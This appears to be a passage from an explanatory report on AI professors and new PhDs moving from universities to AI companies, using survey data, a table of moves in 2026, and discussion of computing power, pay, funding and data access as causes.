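The most widely quoted figures cover new PhD graduates rather than professors. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks the jobs that new AI PhDs take in the United States and Canada.

| Sector | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 | +8 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 | +66 |
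| Government | 3 | 9 | +6 |
| Total | 362 | 442 | +80 |

Industry's share fell from 77 percent to 65 percent because universities hired more people while company hiring stayed about the same. A chart in the index shows industry at 63 percent for 2024, apparently because it also counts graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. Stanford HAI concluded that the figures cast doubt on a "brain drain" from academia.

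They do challenge it for new graduates, but only partly. Companies still hire about two-thirds of them, whereas in 2011 companies and academia hired equal shares. An academic job may also be a short postdoc, after which the graduate can join a company. The most recent graduates in the data finished in 2024, before the moves that caused the recent alarm.

### How many professors leave

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* provides the best count of departing professors, covering departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in computing. The association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* gives the reasons for 267 faculty losses in 2025, reported by 98 departments.

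| Reason for the loss | Faculty |
|---|---|
| Retired | 105 |
| Took an academic job elsewhere | 101 |
| Took a non-academic job | 20 |
| Switched to part time | 11 |
| Died, other or unknown | 30 |

The AI Index, which draws on the same survey, reports about 4,200 tenure-track faculty in 2024–25, so the 20 who left for jobs outside academia were roughly one in 200. They came from only 14 departments, and most departments lost nobody this way.

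The survey is a poor guide to dual appointments, though. It has no category for professors on leave, so the three Microsoft hires would probably not add to its count if they went on leave. Farhadi's apparent cut to a half-time post would have counted as a switch to part time, but in an earlier year. The survey also covers all of computing, so stable numbers in other fields could hide a serious loss in AI. It leaves out the mathematicians, physicists and economists whom AI companies now also hire.

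Departments also hire from industry. In 2025 they hired 55 people from companies, or 13 percent of the new hires whose origin they reported. The association describes these hires as concentrated outside the tenure track, but its percentages suggest that about 24 of the 218 new assistant professors came from industry, the only source it lists besides other schools, postdocs and new doctorates. If so, departments hired slightly more assistant professors from industry than the total number of faculty they lost to non-academic jobs.

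The exchange is still uneven because a new assistant professor needs years to build the kind of research group that a senior professor leaves behind. The figures also don't show how many of the people arriving from industry had been professors before.

A much rougher count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The count includes people hired over many years, so it can't be compared directly with one year of departures. It also very likely includes only a small share of all professors with company jobs, since the Allen School alone had 19 of them in January 2024.

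Paper authorship is another possible measure, but it has become less reliable. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author rose over the period as a whole, but fell noticeably after peaking between 2018 and 2021. Researchers who join a company and stop publishing disappear from the data, so the decline probably doesn't mean that researchers are returning to universities.

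### Professors who moved in 2026

In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that professors were leaving top universities for AI labs at a faster rate. 张 summarised the report for Chinese readers in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* and listed four moves from that year. The table adds others, including one from before 2025 as background.

| Professor | University | Company | Start | Reported status |
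|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahul Jain | Southern California | Google DeepMind | March 2026 | On academic leave |
| Sanmi Koyejo | Stanford | Meta | July 2026 | Unclear whether he will keep teaching or take full leave |
| Bo Li | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Meta | July 2026 | Not reported |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Maryland | Anthropic | July 2026 | Not reported |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Toronto | OpenAI | Announced July 2026 | Not reported |
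| Andrew Hall and Chad Jones | Stanford (business school) | Not reported | 2026–27 | Away for the year |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Not reported |

张 gives Barkeshli's university as Virginia, which looks like a mistake, since he has been a physics professor at Maryland.

The last column is mostly empty, and it would be for the Washington professors too. Reporters usually cover the new job and say little about the old one, so readers often can't tell whether someone resigned or took a one-year leave. Jain's case is the clearest.

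The hiring has also spread beyond computer science. Tsimerman, a mathematician, won the top award in his field and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division, according to *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026). Between May and late July, Google and Anthropic also hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia. Jones, an economist, may well be the one from Stanford.

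According to 爱范儿, Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, said that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a running joke in his circles.

### Whether people on leave come back

Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, told The Information that professors on leave are supposed to learn things at a company that they couldn't learn on campus, then return and teach them to students. He doubts that this will continue. He expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment.

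Past behaviour partly supports him. About 70 percent of the AI researchers who moved from universities to companies were still in industry five years later, according to 爱范儿's account of the study of 42,000 researchers that the Becker Friedman Institute also summarised. The other 30 percent had left industry, but some may have gone to nonprofits or government rather than back to a university. These researchers also moved when the gap in resources between universities and companies was smaller.

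Five years is longer than most of Washington's leave limits. If Washington's professors behave like the researchers in that study, many will reach their limit while they still want to stay at the company.

### Computing power

Most explanations for the moves begin with computing power. When Berkeley's Dragan joined Google DeepMind, she said that safety research on frontier models required data, computing power and a budget that she could get there. Farhadi reportedly left Ai2 for much the same reason.

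The figures on who builds AI models fit this explanation. According to 爱范儿, university labs independently developed about 65 percent of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10 percent in the 2020s. Stanford HAI found that industry now produces more than 90 percent of notable models and that the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it grows about 36-fold in three years, so a university that bought a respectable cluster in 2022 and couldn't afford to expand it would have been far behind by 2025.

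These figures show where models are built, but not why any particular person moved. A professor can also do important AI research without training a frontier model. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* reports that academia is still the leading source of the most highly cited AI research. Before Koyejo left Stanford, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model.

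Public money can also narrow the gap. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich worked with the national supercomputing centre to build Apertus, a freely available language model. Schneier recommends this kind of public project as an alternative to competing with companies on pay. In the United States, the $152 million OMAI project has a similar aim. Such projects give academics a large model they can study in full, but don't give each professor the means to train one.

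Computing power probably explains the moves of people who build large models, such as the Washington group, better than it explains the hiring of economists, because an economist who studies employment doesn't need thousands of chips.

### Pay

The pay gap between industry and universities has widened greatly for the highest-paid AI researchers. In 2001, the top 1 percent in industry earned $595,000, about twice as much as the top 1 percent in universities. Two decades later, they earned $1.94 million, about five times as much as their university counterparts, according to inflation-adjusted figures from the Becker Friedman Institute. Average academic salaries, including those of AI researchers, fell in real terms over the same period.

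Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, named computing power, data and the prospect of AI companies going public among the things drawing faculty away, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Someone who joins and receives shares before a company goes public may gain far more than a salary. This matters less for the Washington hires, because Microsoft has been public for decades.

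Money alone is a weaker explanation than it appears from these numbers. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that hedge funds were already paying some new PhDs more than $1 million a year, so professors who cared only about pay could have gone there. Top industry pay also took off around 2012, after a breakthrough in image recognition, but moves from universities to companies accelerated around 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. That delay suggests that something besides pay changed, such as the kind of research that only companies could afford. But companies may simply have started hiring more people then, and the study can't determine which explanation is right.

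The same research also found that, since about 2017, a growing share of AI academics' income has come from second jobs. Some professors are therefore earning part of industry's higher pay while keeping their university posts. This is further evidence that counting only the professors who leave misses much of industry's hiring from universities.

Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as those over 40, according to 爱范儿's summary. That fits the pay explanation, since younger academics generally earn less and have more working years to benefit from a higher salary. Many of them also don't have tenure to lose.

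### Research funding

The gap between public and private research funding predates the current American cuts. In 2021 the federal government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The cuts have pushed some scientists out of American universities. *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, describes scientists moving to foreign universities that recruit them with promises of stable funding and academic freedom. The story isn't about AI labs, but it shows that a researcher whose main problem is a lost grant may have somewhere to go besides a company.

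A general shortage of university posts also seems an unlikely explanation. In a fixed group of computing departments, the numbers of assistant, associate and full professors all fell in 2025, the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks had shrunk together. Yet departments planned to increase their assistant professors by 11.5 percent the next year. The most common reason for a failed search was that candidates turned down the offer (45 of 98 cases). Only seven departments were leaving a vacancy open for administrative reasons. The Computing Research Association doesn't report where the candidates went instead, so some may have taken jobs at other universities.

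Funding could still matter, since a professor with a secure salary may have no way to pay for experiments. In that case, the funding explanation is hard to separate from the computing explanation, because the money would buy computing.

### Data and unreleased models

The fourth explanation is that researchers inside companies can study things that outsiders can't see. Stanford HAI found that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold the training code, the size of the dataset and the number of parameters. Sending questions to a frontier model gives a professor only limited evidence of why it behaves as it does.

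Access to company data and unreleased models may have motivated more of the recent hires than computing power did. An economist at an AI company might see how customers use its products months before official statistics appear, and a safety researcher could test a model before its release. But there is less evidence for this motive than for computing power. Dragan and Soule both mentioned data, but nobody seems to have surveyed the professors who moved about how much access mattered to them.

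Secrecy may also lead to more secrecy, because outsiders have more reason to join companies that publish less, and each researcher who joins leaves one fewer person publishing openly. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, was trying to persuade academics to avoid big technology companies and publish more of their research, in response to frontier companies' decision to publish less of theirs.

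Joining a lab gives researchers access to company data but can make them less independent. Tiku reported concerns that company backing could distort how the newly hired economists approach their research, which is meant for policymakers. She also cites the economists' strong records as independent scholars. But even if a researcher is completely honest, outsiders can't easily check conclusions drawn from a company's private data.

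### Researchers who stay in universities

Some people have turned the labs down. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that if professors and students keep leaving universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. The argument is strongest for scholars of law and public policy, whose value depends heavily on their independence, and weaker for researchers whose work requires a large model.

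Applications to the University of Chicago's computer science PhD programme rose by about 12 percent over a few years, according to its chair, who told Fortune in 2025 that he was under pressure to hire more faculty. Many of those applicants may want the degree for the industry jobs it leads to, but they need professors to teach them while they study, and companies are hiring professors.

The Linux Foundation accepts that academia may be regaining some of its appeal to people early in their careers, but it is more worried about losing the field's top researchers, because they train the next generation. The figures for new graduates don't measure that loss. A university could hire three promising assistant professors for each famous professor it loses and still have nobody with experience of building a large model.

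### How the Washington hires compare

The Microsoft hires are typical in several ways. They joined a large, long-established company, like the researchers who drove the rise in such moves. Farhadi reportedly moved for scale, the most common motive. The Microsoft hires had also worked on open models, as had Koyejo's student and Jain, who studied training methods for small open models before he went to DeepMind. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's computing college, warned that moves to companies with closed models weaken the West's ability to compete with China's open ones. The Washington group, which worked on OLMo and Molmo, is probably the best example of her point.

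Krishna, an assistant professor, best fits the pattern of early-career researchers leaving for industry, while Farhadi fits it least because he is a senior professor and was hired as an executive.

The three professors are unusual mainly because they came to Microsoft from second jobs at Ai2, so the biggest immediate loss was to a nonprofit institute, which a survey of university faculty would not show. They also moved with colleagues. Microsoft hired at least ten people from Ai2, whereas the professors on The Information's list came from four different universities.

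Washington's leave policy also helps make the case unusual, because a professor on one-third leave can keep both jobs indefinitely. Few of the professors in the 2026 reports are known to have an arrangement that could last beyond a year or two. By 2024, about a quarter of the tenure-track faculty in Washington's Allen School had joint jobs with companies. Computing departments across the United States and Canada reported only 11 switches to part time in 2025, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference, because most joint jobs involve leave, which the national survey doesn't count.
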